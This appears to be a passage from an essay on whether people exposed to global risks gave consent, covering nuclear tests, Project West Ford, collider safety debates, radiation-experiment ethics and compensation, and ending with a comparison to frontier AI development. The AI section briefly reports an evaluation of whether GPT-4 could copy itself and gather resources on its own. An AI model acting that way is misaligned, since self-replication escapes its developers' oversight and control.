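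In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not concede that they had needed anyone's consent, and they kept testing underground. Fallout dropped sharply, although France and China did not sign the treaty.

A decade later Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its tests in Polynesia. Australia argued that depositing fallout on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty. In June 1973 the court told France to avoid spreading fallout over either country while the case continued. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and tested anyway. In 1974 it announced that it would move its tests underground, and the court ruled by nine votes to six that there was nothing left to decide. No court has therefore settled whether a country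 needs its neighbours' consent to spread fallout over them.

### Needles in orbit

In Project West Ford, the US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to put a belt of copper needles around the Earth. Soldiers could bounce radio signals off the needles if an enemy cut undersea cables or jammed other channels. A first attempt in 1961 failed because the needles did not spread out. In 1963 a satellite released about 480 million of them, each less than two centimetres long.

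Astronomers around the world objected that the belt of needles might interfere with their observations, and the Soviet Union accused the Americans of dirtying space. The harm turned out to be slight. The designers had chosen an orbit where the pressure of sunlight would push most of the needles into the atmosphere within a few years. They had published the plan beforehand, and the US National Academy of Sciences had examined it.

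West Ford was therefore much better conducted than Bravo and put nobody's life at risk, but one country still decided for everyone who looks at the sky. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 now requires governments to consult other countries before an experiment that might interfere harmfully with their activities in space, but it does not require their consent.

### Particle colliders and the price of a small probability

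In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, might destroy the Earth by producing strangelets, hypothetical lumps of an unusual kind of matter. If strangelets existed and the collider made a stable one with a negative charge, it might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the planet. Theorists thought each of these steps very unlikely.

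Two groups of physicists, led by Wit Busza and Arnon Dar, also looked for natural evidence that the collider was safe. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and stars have not been turning into strange matter at a noticeable rate. From such facts, Dar's group calculated that the chance of the collider quickly destroying the Earth during its ten-year run was below 2 in 100 million.

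Kent asks whether a limit of one in 50 million is low enough. With 6 billion people alive at the time, a risk at that limit would mean 120 expected deaths. At Busza's most cautious limit, one in 100,000, the figure would be 60,000. Kent thinks no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, and that a risk with the same expected death toll is at least as bad. The head of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

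Kent also compares the collider with radioactive waste. British guidelines at the time set a limit of one in a million on the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so the limit for a collider should be about a billion times lower, or one in a million billion a year. Counting future generations would lower it much further.

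These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and Kent accepts that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. But theories can be mistaken, as the designers of Bravo discovered. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the theoretical argument contains a serious error, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The risk is then one in a million rather than zero. Toby Ord and two colleagues made this point about colliders in 2010.

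The larger natural dangers humanity already faces, such as the roughly one-in-100-million yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike, are a weak defence of the collider. Nobody chooses to send an asteroid, and people who live with one danger have not thereby agreed to let others add to it. A better defence is that physics brings benefits. Kent accepts that these could justify some risk, but points out that Brookhaven called the risk negligible instead of arguing that it was worth taking.

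Kent's most serious complaint is that Brookhaven relied on physicists whose personal standards of acceptable risk might not match the public's. The first version of the paper by Busza's group described some of its limits on the risk, including one of about one in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew such comments after Kent criticised them. As far as Kent knows, Brookhaven did not seek fresh government approval or publicise the change. He wants society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes an experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

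Two men who distrusted the physicists sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's machine near Geneva. An American appeals court ruled in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm gave them no right to sue. The collider has run for years without causing the harm they feared, and they were almost certainly wrong about the physics. But someone with a well-founded fear might fail the same test, because any harm from an untried technology is still in the future.

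### Judging officials by the standards of their time

President Bill Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994, chaired by the bioethicist Ruth Faden. Its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* covers research between 1944 and 1974, including deliberate releases of radiation into the environment. In the Green Run of December 1949, for example, a plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State secretly released radioactive iodine over its neighbours to help the military learn how to detect Soviet bomb factories.

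The committee had to decide whether it was fair to condemn people for ignoring rules that society adopted later. It used three kinds of standard:

- Basic moral principles that people already accepted in the 1940s, such as not deceiving others or using them merely as a means.
- Government policies of the period. In 1953, for instance, the defence secretary adopted consent rules based on the Nuremberg Code for some military research, but in a secret memorandum that many researchers never saw.
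- The professional ethics of doctors at the time.

ACHRE also separated whether an act was wrong from whether the person who did it deserves blame. A doctor in 1950 who gave a patient a radioactive tracer without asking acted wrongly, but the custom of his profession may partly excuse him. Senior officials had less excuse, because they had written rules and failed to enforce them. The committee added that it would not blame an official for ignoring a rule that was itself immoral.

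These standards make it harder to dismiss the criticism as hindsight. Even without modern research ethics, the officials who moved the Bikinians knew that they should not lie to people in their care. The standards are more lenient about honest mistakes, such as misjudging Bravo's yield.

The committee discussed the Marshallese and American uranium miners in the same chapter, under the heading "Observational Data Gathering". From 1950, government doctors studied the miners for lung disease but did not tell them how dangerous the air was, partly because the mine owners might otherwise have kept the doctors out. *Righting Past Wrongs*, the government's response, notes that many of the wrongs in the experiments were failures to obtain consent or disclose risks, and that the subjects did not necessarily fall ill.

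### Who received compensation

In 1990 the US Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, in which it apologised to uranium miners and people living downwind of the Nevada tests, and acknowledged that the government had "involuntarily subjected" them to danger for national security. Residents of certain counties who developed certain cancers could claim $50,000, and miners $100,000. Claimants did not have to prove that radiation had caused a particular tumour, which is usually impossible to prove.

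The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act left out the people around the Trinity test site, and Congress let the programme lapse in June 2024. A budget law of July 2025 revived it, raised the payment for people downwind of tests to $100,000 and included those in New Mexico for the first time. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply. People who drank contaminated water as babies in July 1945 were about 80 when they became eligible, and many of their neighbours had already died.

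A separate settlement with the Marshallese, which took effect in 1986, gave them a $150 million trust fund and barred them from suing the United States. A tribunal later assessed their claims at more than $2.3 billion, and no claimant has received full payment. The US government estimates that it has paid the affected communities about $850 million. The Marshall Islands asked Congress for more in 2000, but Congress has not acted.

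The islanders had approved the settlement in a vote, but OHCHR points out that they were still under American authority at the time and that the United States controlled much of the relevant information. Their consent therefore had some of the same defects as the Bikinians' agreement in 1946.

### How far AI resembles nuclear testing

Frontier AI developers, like the bomb makers, mostly judge the safety of their own work. Häggström notes that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 closely resembles the end of the ignition report. OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", and released the model. AI developers also expose people in other countries to risk, as the bomb testers did, and those people have no more say over decisions made in San Francisco than the Marshallese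 had over decisions made in Washington.

AI developers are less able to rule out a catastrophe than the Los Alamos physicists were. The physicists had a well-tested theory of how hot gases behave, so they could make the worst assumptions and still show that a nuclear fire in the atmosphere would go out. No comparable theory predicts what an AI system far more capable than humans would do. Developers can test the models they have, but they cannot calculate a safety margin for a future one.

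AI developers have been much more open than the makers of the atomic bomb. Compton's fears appeared in a magazine only after 17 years, whereas the heads of AI companies have publicly warned of extinction. This is an improvement because citizens can use such warnings to press for laws. But a warning by itself helps only people who can act on it. With a warning, the people of Rongelap could have left by ship, but nobody can move away from a global AI risk. Under ACHRE's approach, public warnings also make developers easier to blame if a disaster follows, because they cannot claim they did not know of the risk.

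The Manhattan Project's leaders had a better excuse for haste than AI companies do. They were fighting a world war and feared that Germany would build the bomb first. AI companies make a similar argument about rivals and China, but they are not at war. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, he left the project, but nearly all his colleagues carried on. Anyone who takes a risk because of a rival should keep checking that the rival is still a threat.

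AI developers are private companies seeking customers, so they cannot claim to act for citizens' defence, as the governments that tested nuclear weapons could. But companies are easier to sue. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah found the US government liable for some of the cancers downwind of the Nevada tests, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because the law protects officials' policy decisions from such claims. A company would not have that protection, although its victims could sue only after a disaster, and only if the courts still functioned.

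The people at risk from AI could gain more from it than the people at risk from nuclear testing gained from the tests. Officials told the Bikinians that giving up their atoll would serve mankind, but offered them little in return. Supporters of testing could say that nuclear weapons had the enormous benefit of deterring a third world war, but a Marshallese fisherman had more to fear from the tests than from the Soviet army. AI might produce medicines that he could use. If it does, developers have a stronger justification than the bomb testers had, but they still have not asked for his consent.

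The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests shows that governments can sharply reduce a global exposure without first agreeing on who has the right to consent to it. That ban was easier to verify than a ban on AI training would be, because fallout drifts across borders and other countries can detect it by sampling the air. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so governments would have to inspect data centres and track chips.
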